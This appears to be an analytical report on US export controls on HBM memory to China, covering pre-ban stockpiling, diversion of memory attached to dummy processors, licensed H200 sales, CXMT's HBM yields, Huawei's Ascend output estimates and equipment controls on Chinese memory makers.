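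The main test for finished accelerators is total processing performance. This is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of nearly 16,000. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its size. Between 1,600 and 4,800, whether a chip is controlled also depends on its performance per square millimetre. Below 1,600, the control-list entry does not apply.

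The licence rules for an HBM3E stack therefore depend on what it is packaged with. On its own, it needs a licence that a Chinese buyer will almost certainly not get. Inside an H200, it falls under Washington's current policy on that accelerator. Attached to a processor that scores under 1,600, it may need no licence under this entry.

### Thirteen million stacks before the deadline

BIS gave exporters about four weeks' notice of the rule. According to AI Frontiers, the US government had been signalling controls on HBM for nine months before that. Chinese companies used this time to buy HBM.

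In SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks. They attribute 11.4 million to direct supply from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance date, and the remaining 1.6 million to other makers and other routes. AI Frontiers reaches the same total by adding the 7 million from that month to 6 million that Huawei and Baidu bought from Samsung earlier. That would mean all 13 million came from Samsung, but AI Frontiers also notes that Huawei uses some HBM from SK Hynix, which fits the SemiAnalysis breakdown better.

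If each of the seven million stacks held eight DRAM dies, Samsung shipped 56 million dies, which would take about 100,000 wafers even if every die worked. That is a lot for one month, so much of this memory probably came from stock that Samsung had already built up. Samsung may have had so much to sell because, according to Patel and colleagues, it had failed to become a supplier to Western accelerator makers, which made Chinese customers an important outlet.

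The HBM rule did not prohibit these sales before the compliance date, but sales to Huawei were already restricted because the company was on the Entity List and subject to the 2020 foreign direct product rule. Patel and colleagues believe that other Chinese customers bought Samsung's stacks and passed them on to Huawei.

A teardown supports part of this account. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910C and found HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both makers say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. The teardown shows that Korean memory reached Huawei, but not how many stacks did or who resold them. Those details rest on analysts' estimates, as does the figure of about 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators that the stockpile could supply.

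### Diversion and smuggling

Some memory still reached China after the deadline. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025. The resulting chips looked exempt from the HBM rule, and buyers in China could remove the memory. Patel and colleagues, who first exposed the trade, describe the processors as non-functional.

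The wording of the rule suggests that the exporters may have broken it, although AI Frontiers calls their method a loophole. Processing can hardly be the dominant function of a chip that does no useful processing. If they did break the rule, the weakness was in enforcement, since a customs officer cannot easily tell a working processor from a dummy. In January 2025, BIS tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies are expected to make, in a rule that also amended the December controls (BIS, 2025).

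Neither account gives a number for the diverted stacks. If Patel and colleagues counted them among the "other" routes in their total, there were at most 1.6 million. The revenues of the companies involved have returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues think the trade has stopped. That is reasonable evidence about those companies, but it would not reveal a new supplier.

The case that separate stacks are still being smuggled is even weaker. AI Frontiers infers it because foreign HBM is much better than China's own and smugglers already move finished accelerators. Patel and colleagues also say there could be other sources of HBM, but don't identify one. Smuggling is plausible because the stacks are small and valuable, but neither account documents a shipment.

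### How the rule could be tighter

AI Frontiers proposes that BIS issue future controls with as little warning as possible, even if that gives allies less time to agree. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a rule that took effect on the day it was announced would have kept up to 7 million stacks out of China, more than half of the total. It would not have stopped the 4.4 million that Samsung had already sent. To stop those as well, officials would have had to keep the plan secret during months of talks with South Korea. Patel and colleagues want closer cooperation with Seoul, which would make it harder to act without warning.

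Other proposals deal with enforcement. AI Frontiers recommends that BIS warn packaging companies about orders for memory that a buyer could easily remove, and investigate the firms behind the earlier diversion. It supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill from April 2025 that would pay whistleblowers out of the penalties. It also supports a 60% increase in BIS's budget to $303 million, which implies a previous budget of about $190 million. Rewards for whistleblowers seem well suited to this trade, because an employee at a packaging plant can recognise removable memory more easily than an inspector at a port can.

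AI Frontiers also argues that the thresholds should track what China can mass-produce. CXMT already makes HBM2, so the ban on buying HBM2 abroad will matter less as CXMT's output grows, while the ban on HBM3E will matter for longer. Most of the remaining proposals concern the machines used to make HBM.

### HBM inside Nvidia's H200

An H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, each holding 24 gigabytes. The December 2025 decision to let China buy the H200 therefore also let in memory several years ahead of anything Chinese companies could buy separately. BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

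Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and under the arrangement they pass through the United States and incur a 25% tariff before they go to China. Each buyer's US licence is understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

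In July 2026, the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had received similar amounts. If five companies each received that many, they had about 50,000 accelerators containing 300,000 memory stacks, a small addition to the earlier 13 million.

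By then Beijing was withholding approval for large imports to reduce dependence on American technology, leaving about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

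The reported stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Kessler's testimony suggests that large shipments before the summer were unlikely. Either the count is too high or most of the chips do not appear in Nvidia's figure for licensed sales to China.

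On December 9, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of accelerators comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Blackwell is the generation after the H200.

### Would the sales weaken Huawei?

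Supporters of the H200 decision argue that Chinese companies with access to American chips will not want Huawei's. Huawei would then lose revenue, and Chinese programmers would keep writing software for Nvidia's products. AI Frontiers, which favours tighter controls, accepts that this was part of the reasoning and adds that the argument depends on keeping the HBM ban strong. If Huawei could buy good memory, its chips would compete more closely with Nvidia's.

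Opponents answer that memory limits how many accelerators China can make, and that selling China finished accelerators gets around that limit. Patel and colleagues call HBM the bottleneck and point out that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to the machines that print circuits. Epoch AI, a research group, also identifies HBM as Huawei's main constraint, and expects the company to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

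The disagreement depends on whether Huawei can sell everything it makes. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power, Huawei can supply 30, and imports supply 20. Buyers are short by 50, so Huawei sells all 30 units. Imports would have to exceed 70 before Huawei lost any sales. The market probably looked like this in 2026, because Huawei was short of memory and Chinese demand for computing power was growing. If so, H200s would have added to Huawei's chips without replacing them.

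The argument for sales is stronger over several years. Developers used to Nvidia's software might stay with it after Huawei's output grows, and Huawei would have less reason to expect a captive market. Beijing's behaviour gives this some support. It kept out accelerators that its own companies wanted, which makes sense if it thought imports would hold back domestic chipmakers. It may also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again. Either way, allowing sales could not weaken Huawei much while Beijing was turning most of the chips away.

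Selling H200s gives Chinese AI developers more computing power but does little to relieve the memory shortage at Huawei's packaging plants. An H200's memory is bonded into a finished package, unlike the loosely attached stacks in the earlier diversion, so Huawei cannot readily use it in an Ascend. Beijing asked for sales of separate stacks, which would give Huawei more accelerators to sell.

### What the ban costs the memory makers

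When BIS announced the ban, The Next Platform predicted that memory denied to China would go to Nvidia, AMD and other accelerator makers. If so, the ban costs a memory maker the difference between what a Chinese customer would have paid and what the next-best use of the same factory brings in.

AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks of the final month at more than $1 billion, or at least $143 each. A typical HBM2E stack holds 16 gigabytes, or 128 gigabits. At a trade ratio of three, the same wafer capacity could have produced 384 gigabits of conventional DRAM. At the pre-boom price of 20 to 30 cents a gigabit, it would have sold for $77 to $115. Giving up the Chinese customer therefore cost Samsung perhaps $30 to $65 in revenue per stack, and more if it had no other buyer for memory it had already made.

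By the third quarter of 2026, the average price of DRAM was $1.90 a gigabit, so the same 384 gigabits would have sold for about $730. A Chinese customer would have had to offer five times the 2024 price to make the stack worth producing. The ratio of three applies to HBM3E, and older HBM may take up less capacity. But even at a ratio of two, the DRAM made instead would bring in $486, and it would avoid the extra cost of stacking HBM. So the ban costs the memory makers almost nothing in lost sales during the shortage.

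Licensed accelerators have the opposite effect on other buyers because they use scarce memory. If 600,000 H200s really are in Hong Kong, they contain 3.6 million stacks, or 86 million gigabytes, of HBM3E. At three gigabytes of conventional DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM3E, the same wafers could have produced enough DRAM for about 16 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

The ban would cost memory makers more if memory prices fell. In a glut like that of 2023, they may have no other profitable use for production lines whose HBM they cannot sell to China, and Samsung in particular has sold a lot there when it lacked other customers. By then, Chinese suppliers may also have taken some of the customers the Korean companies had to give up.

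## How many AI chips can China build with the memory it can get?

Chinese accelerator makers have three sources of HBM in 2026: leftover stacks bought before the US ban, smuggled stacks, and a small output from Chinese factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. Half of those will use no HBM, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM.

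### From stacks to accelerators

A supply of HBM limits the number of accelerators as follows:

accelerators = (usable stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) × packaging yield

Packaging yield, the share of finished packages that work, matters because a package that fails usually takes its memory with it.

The pre-ban stockpile of 13 million stacks is enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators, at eight stacks each. AI Frontiers and Patel and colleagues both publish this figure, which leaves out packaging losses. At the 80% yield that Epoch AI assumes, the stockpile is enough for 1.3 million.

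Huawei had used most of the HBM stockpile by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of it, or 10.4 million stacks. Huawei made about 300,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 610,000 of the 910C, which has twice as much memory. Including losses, these chips took 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Smuggled HBM used in 2025 probably left Huawei with enough extra stock for a further 150,000. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would use up the stockpile.

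| Huawei accelerator | Memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Low-power DRAM or something close to it | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM from the stockpile, stretched by smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these have the arithmetic speed of about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

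The smuggling figure is the weakest in the table, and Epoch AI calls it speculative. Its researchers took the unusually high revenue of two distributors suspected of smuggling and converted it into memory at $15 a gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. That fits prices in late 2025, when a stack of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars in China, according to a Shenzhen broker quoted in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). By November 2026 the broker's price was about $4,000. If the distributors raised their prices too, the same revenue in 2026 would correspond to far fewer stacks.

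The news investigation that Stan summarises also suggests that the trade in memory attached to useless processors continued after it seemed to have stopped in 2025. Workshops in China heat the packages to soften the solder and lift off the memory, but many stacks crack or warp. The account relies on unnamed dealers and gives no volumes. It also reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT. At $4,000 each, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI estimates the price of the whole accelerator at around $20,000.

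### Seven million dies or seven million stacks?

In February 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese factories would make about 7 million HBM dies during the year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100. The article assumes eight stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 70%.

The two figures are inconsistent. At eight dies per stack, 7 million dies make 875,000 stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough for 109,000 accelerators, of which 70%, or 77,000, would work. The published figure follows only if the 7 million are stacks, since 7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 is about 612,000. "Dies" is probably a mistake for "stacks", because the same article calls Samsung's stacks "chips".

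But seven million stacks would be a remarkable output. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They seem to have left out packaging losses. At Epoch AI's loss rate, 2 million stacks would be enough for 200,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators is for 950DTs, which use four stacks each and would need about 1.2 million stacks in total at the same yield.

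| Estimate | Chinese HBM in 2026 | Stacks per accelerator | Packaging yield | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | about 2 million stacks | 8 | not deducted | 250,000–300,000 |
| AI Frontiers, as published | 7 million "dies" | 8 | 70% | about 600,000 |
| AI Frontiers, if the unit is dies | 875,000 stacks | 8 | 70% | about 77,000 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei only | about 1.2 million stacks | 4 | 80% | about 240,000 |

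Wafer capacity offers a rough check. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, so only wafers started by the end of July could go into accelerators finished in 2026. If capacity grew steadily, that is about 110,000 wafers, each with room for roughly 500 HBM dies. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the dies and 70% of the stacks built from working dies are good, which gives about 15 good stacks per wafer and 1.7 million in all.

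CXMT would have needed about 460,000 wafers to make 7 million stacks at those yields. The AI Frontiers figure is therefore too high if it counts stacks and probably too low if it counts dies. The other estimates agree more closely, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, the firm where Patel and Wang work.

### Is any Chinese company making HBM in volume?

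CXMT planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026. It missed that date and had placed no orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In June, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die HBM3 stacks reliably. They thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip to HBM3E, which customers would want in 2027.

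Reports conflict on when CXMT began making HBM3E. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making it in small quantities. On October 28, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said production was still to come. One of them expected limited production within two months. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. By December 7, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reported that limited production was under way and named Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the designer Cambricon as recipients of the samples.

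The accounts may describe different stages of the same work. In risk production, a factory runs early wafers before it has fully proved the process. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest. None of these reports describes large output, and Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, concluded on November 25 that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

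That conclusion makes Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM look optimistic. Those accelerators would need more than a million working stacks, which is hard to reconcile with samples and trial runs. Without those accelerators, Huawei's total for 2026 would be about 1.26 million.

### Why so few of the stacks work

Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters. If each wafer holds the same number of dies, CXMT uses about 2.8 times as many wafers for each good stack. In tests, CXMT's samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT's HBM3E will probably also cost more than its foreign rivals' products.

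HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter requirements, so more of them fail before stacking starts. Stacking then adds heat stress, cracks, warped dies and bad joints. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method, which joins all the dies in a stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. The method is fast and carries heat away well, but thin dies warp more easily. SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese company that makes its compound, so CXMT will have to develop one with another supplier. Factories solve most of these problems through practice, so CXMT's yield should rise as it makes more stacks.

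CXMT has had a financial reason not to practise making HBM much. Like its foreign rivals, it earned more from a wafer of conventional DRAM than from a wafer of HBM at 2026 prices. Standard memory brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025, and Wang and colleagues point out that its prospectus for a stock market listing did not mention HBM. The worldwide DRAM shortage has thus strengthened the US ban by increasing the sales CXMT gives up for every wafer it moves to HBM.

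Beijing could override that calculation. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to raise CXMT's HBM capacity to 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, out of a total of about 500,000. Even at a yield of 25%, 100,000 wafers a month would produce 18 million stacks a year, more than the whole pre-ban stockpile. China therefore has enough DRAM wafers but lacks factory lines equipped for HBM and experience in running them.

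### Huawei's own memory and YMTC's part

In September 2025 Huawei announced two memory designs of its own for the Ascend 950 series. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) describes HiBL 1.0 as the cheaper design, for processing prompts and running recommendation systems, and HiZQ 2.0 as the faster one, for training models and generating text. An accelerator with HiZQ 2.0 has 144 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second.

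Huawei has not disclosed who makes HiBL or HiZQ. AI Frontiers thought the most likely manufacturer was CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners. HiBL may not be HBM in the usual sense. In a picture that appears to show the Ascend 950PR, the memory modules are too far from the processor to be HBM, and Epoch AI infers that they contain low-power DRAM or a custom product from CXMT. There is no similar evidence about HiZQ. It could contain Chinese DRAM or foreign dies, so Huawei's shipments do not prove that China can make HBM in large quantities.

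Huawei is due to present a newer HBM design at an engineering conference on February 16, 2027. It has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, according to 王, and five layers that Huawei joins by hybrid bonding. Hybrid bonding joins the copper contacts of two pieces of silicon directly, without the solder bumps of ordinary HBM, which allows more connections in the same area. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) also reports that the design has twice the pin density of the Korean companies' current products. A wide connection would let Huawei reach high bandwidth with slower memory dies. It is unclear whether the design has any link to the Ascend series.

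Huawei's process bonds whole wafers before cutting them, which makes yield harder to control. A maker that stacks separate dies can test them first and throw out the bad ones, but when whole wafers are bonded, a bad die in any layer spoils the whole stack. If 90% of the dies on each of five wafers work, 59% of the stacks work (0.9⁵). At 70% per layer, 17% of the stacks work, and at the 35% that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM dies, about 0.5% do. Spare circuits can rescue some faulty dies, but bonding whole wafers needs a mature DRAM process.

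YMTC has the most experience with hybrid bonding in China. It makes flash memory by building the cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonding the two, and Samsung has licensed its patents (Chen, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, 2026). There is less evidence that YMTC makes HBM. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) lists a TrendForce report from September 2025 that YMTC was moving into HBM, but a plan reported a year earlier doesn't show that YMTC has a product. Epoch AI's model leaves out YMTC and, besides CXMT, includes only XMC, a smaller company, at a tenth of CXMT's output.

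### Why generating text depends on bandwidth

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For every token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, out of memory. The time this takes is at least the longer of two quantities:

- bytes to read ÷ memory bandwidth
- operations to perform ÷ processing speed

Suppose a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each runs on an Ascend 950DT. The chip reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read all the weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in total. The chip performs about a quadrillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would barely speed up the model.

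Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, because a single reading of the weights produces a token for each user. But each conversation also has its own cache of intermediate results, which the accelerator has to read separately. With 50 users and one gigabyte of cache each, it reads 120 gigabytes of weights and caches in 30 milliseconds and does the arithmetic in 7 milliseconds. It therefore produces about 1,670 tokens a second in total. The 950PR has the same processor but a bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes a second, and would produce about 670.

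Slower memory adds almost no time when the model reads a prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens together. With a 2,000-token prompt, the chip loads each weight once and uses it 2,000 times. The arithmetic takes 280 milliseconds, while loading the weights takes 44 milliseconds even on the 950PR.

### Working around the shortage

Huawei designed the 950PR for this prompt-reading stage, called prefill, and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which generates the replies. In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use, and expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, 750,000 accelerators now use slower memory, so Patel and colleagues underrated this workaround. Their objection to slower memory does hold for generating text, however, and a data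 centre must generate text to serve users, so extra 950PRs add little once it has enough to read its prompts.

The workaround uses conventional DRAM, so the HBM ban has moved some Chinese AI demand into a market where supply was already short. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 accelerators need 96 million gigabytes, as much as 6 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. At the average DRAM price of $1.90 a gigabit, the memory for one 950PR would cost about $1,900, far less than smuggled HBM.

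Chinese chipmakers could also put less HBM on each accelerator. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes at the same bandwidth. The smaller version uses a third less memory and can read model weights just as fast, but it holds fewer users' caches. Nvidia is also considering less memory for its Rubin Ultra, according to Epoch AI. It originally planned about a terabyte and may go as low as 192 gigabytes.

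Huawei also connects more accelerators into one system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72 Blackwell processors. The larger number makes up for weaker processors, but the system needs 3,072 stacks of memory, compared with 576 in Nvidia's rack. Huawei's stacks are older, so more than five times as many provide only about twice the total bandwidth.

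Large systems do save some memory traffic with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts. In a small system, each accelerator stores many experts and reads each one for only a few tokens. When the experts are spread over thousands of accelerators, each one processes tokens from many more users every time it is read from memory. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 accelerators in a system due at the end of 2026. At that size, distant accelerators have to share network links, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps traffic between nearby accelerators. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge this.

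Model designers can reduce memory traffic. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the time needed to read the weights, at some risk to accuracy. Other designs compress the cache, or use a small model to generate several tokens that the large model then checks in one reading of its weights. These methods get more output from every memory stack, and Chinese developers have strong reasons to use them. But Nvidia's customers can use them too, so they do more to increase what China can do with its memory than to narrow the gap.

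Zakaria lists more radical substitutes, such as very fast flash, magnetic memory and chips that compute inside the memory, but none is close to wide use.

### Does memory really set the limit?

A shortage of advanced logic dies, rather than memory, could limit how many AI chips China can build. SMIC makes most of Huawei's new processors without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China, and many of its dies fail. If SMIC could supply only a few hundred thousand working processors, more memory would not let China build more AI chips.

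SMIC could probably make the dies for a million Ascend 950 accelerators a year with about 7% of its advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that it will be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2026. The share of dies that work falls exponentially with their area. Epoch AI uses an illustrative yield of 70% for a 137-square-millimetre phone processor, which implies about 35% for a 400-square-millimetre Ascend 950 die. A wafer has room for about 140 of these dies, so about 50 would work. Each accelerator needs two, so if 80% of accelerators survive packaging, making a million a year would take about 4,200 wafers a month.

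The conclusion holds even if yields are much worse. If SMIC gave Huawei 20,000 wafers a month, it could supply 1.5 million accelerators a year with a yield of only about 11%. Huawei also had a reserve of processors from TSMC, which made 2.9 million Ascend dies before the supply was cut off, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

If Huawei had enough memory, a plausible ceiling on its 2026 output would be 2 or 3 million 910Cs, about ten times what Chinese HBM alone could support. Some claims overstate the spare logic capacity. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year, but at the yields above, that would take SMIC's entire advanced capacity and leave nothing for phones or other designers. They also write that 20,000 SMIC wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month, but only about 80 of the large 910C dies fit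 on a wafer, so the total would be 1.6 million a month before any defects.

Higher prices also suggest that memory is a constraint. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised accelerator prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory costs complicated their plans to expand, Reuters reports.

### What would make logic the limit again

A large new supply of HBM would let China build many more AI chips, whether it came from Washington relaxing the ban, more smuggling or better yields at CXMT. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100 equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

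SMIC would struggle to supply the processors. An Ascend 950 has about half an H100's arithmetic speed, so matching one H100 takes two chips, or four working dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, making 11 million H100 equivalents a year would take about 73,000 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses. That is close to SMIC's total advanced capacity for 2027, which Patel and colleagues forecast at 80,000 wafers a month. Better yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, but processor supply would limit Huawei's output long before the company had ten times as much memory.

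The limit is likely to move in that direction even without such a windfall. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and that its accelerators do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's. Multiplied together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, while the gap in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times. The total gap would still be about 100 times, but weak processors would contribute almost as much to it as the shortage of memory.

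Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations of accelerators. SMIC's next process fits only about 20% more transistors per unit of area, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Making the same number of accelerators with four times the silicon in each takes at least four times as many wafers, and more if Huawei enlarges the dies, since larger dies are more likely to be defective.

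Better HBM will require better logic. Starting with HBM4, SK Hynix and Samsung build the stack's base die in a logic process, and they use advanced processes for their fastest products. CXMT could use a 12-nanometre process or make the base die in a DRAM factory, as Micron did for HBM4, but Zakaria estimates that a DRAM base die would reduce CXMT's bandwidth by about 10%. For the generation after HBM4, Micron itself has turned to TSMC for the base die.

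## Do equipment controls on Chinese memory makers worsen the shortage?

China's memory makers could add to the world's supply, but export controls restrict the machines they need. CXMT, the fourth-largest maker of DRAM, would probably have produced more in 2026 without those controls. A rough estimate of the extra output is 3% of the world total, in a year when supply was about 9% too small, but it could be anywhere from almost nothing to the whole shortfall. The shortage has also given CXMT the profits to pay for expansion, which weakens the controls.

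### How US law defines advanced memory

The end-use control applies to Chinese plants that make "advanced-node" chips, so whether a memory factory can buy equipment freely depends on the definition of an advanced memory chip.

The 18-nanometre threshold that BIS set for DRAM in 2022 referred to the half-pitch, which is half the distance between adjacent circuit lines. In December 2024 BIS replaced this test but kept the 128-layer test for flash. Under the new test, a DRAM chip counted as advanced if its memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

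For a standard DRAM cell, the area test sets the same limit as the 2022 half-pitch test, but it is harder to avoid. A standard cell covers six times the square of the half-pitch, so at 18 nanometres it measures 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. Chen reports that CXMT has validated prototypes of a tighter layout that needs only four times the square. A cell with that layout and a half-pitch of 19 nanometres would have escaped the 2022 test, but the newer test covers it because its area would be 1,444 square nanometres. The density test also covers DRAM that gains capacity by stacking cells.

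In January 2025 BIS widened the definition again, to cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres or densities above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in HBM. The new density limit means a 16-gigabit chip counts as advanced if it is smaller than 80 square millimetres, up from about 56 under the December test. Some later accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, still give the 18-nanometre threshold.

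Other rules apply to particular machines, regardless of what the plant using them makes. The December 2024 package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* singles out the machines that etch the deep, narrow holes HBM makers need for the vertical wires.

### Why YMTC and CXMT face different rules

YMTC's place on the Entity List affects all its plants, whatever they make. In December 2024 BIS placed stricter controls on XMC, a YMTC subsidiary that was developing HBM. It gave XMC and fifteen other organisations a "footnote 5" designation, which extends US licensing requirements to a wide range of tools made abroad.

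BIS did not put CXMT on the Entity List, and the company was still unlisted when last reported. This surprised Rhodium Group, which described CXMT as China's leading HBM developer and a major customer of Western toolmakers. Rhodium thought BIS was betting that controls on individual machines would be enough. CXMT can still buy uncontrolled equipment for less advanced plants, but BIS treats two physically connected plants as one. Chinese chipmakers had been building less advanced production lines next to advanced ones and connecting them with a "wafer bridge".

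The rules also depend on where a machine comes from. Japanese and Dutch exporters are exempt from the new foreign direct product rules. South Korea and Singapore could earn the same exemption by adopting equivalent controls, while toolmakers in Taiwan, Malaysia and Israel need US licences regardless. The exemption leaves a gap wherever a Japanese or Dutch rule is looser than the American one. The most important company this affects is ASML, the Dutch firm that dominates lithography, the printing of circuits on wafers.

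Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while they could. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the average price of a lithography machine imported into China rose by more than 200%, according to Rhodium Group. ASML's average price for comparable machines rose by about 20%, so most of the increase came from buyers choosing much more advanced models. Those machines are now in Chinese factories, and new controls can affect them only by restricting spare parts and servicing.

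### The Korean factories in China

Equipment controls also affect South Korean companies that make memory in China. Samsung makes flash in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. In 2025, the press commonly estimated that Wuxi produced 30% to 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM and Xi'an a similar share of Samsung's flash.

If SK Hynix's Wuxi factory handles a third of the company's DRAM wafers, it processes about 200,000 a month, based on the company total that Wang and colleagues forecast for the end of 2026. That is roughly 9% of the world's DRAM wafers. SK Hynix gets more memory from each wafer than CXMT does, so the factory may produce nearly as much DRAM as CXMT.

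The October 2022 rules would have made these plants hard to run, so the US government gave them a temporary exemption and, in 2023, a standing authorisation called validated end-user status. When it withdrew that status in 2025, BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating but did not intend to license expansion or technology upgrades. Samsung and SK Hynix have depended on annual licences since the start of 2026. On December 9, they still had no licences for 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*.

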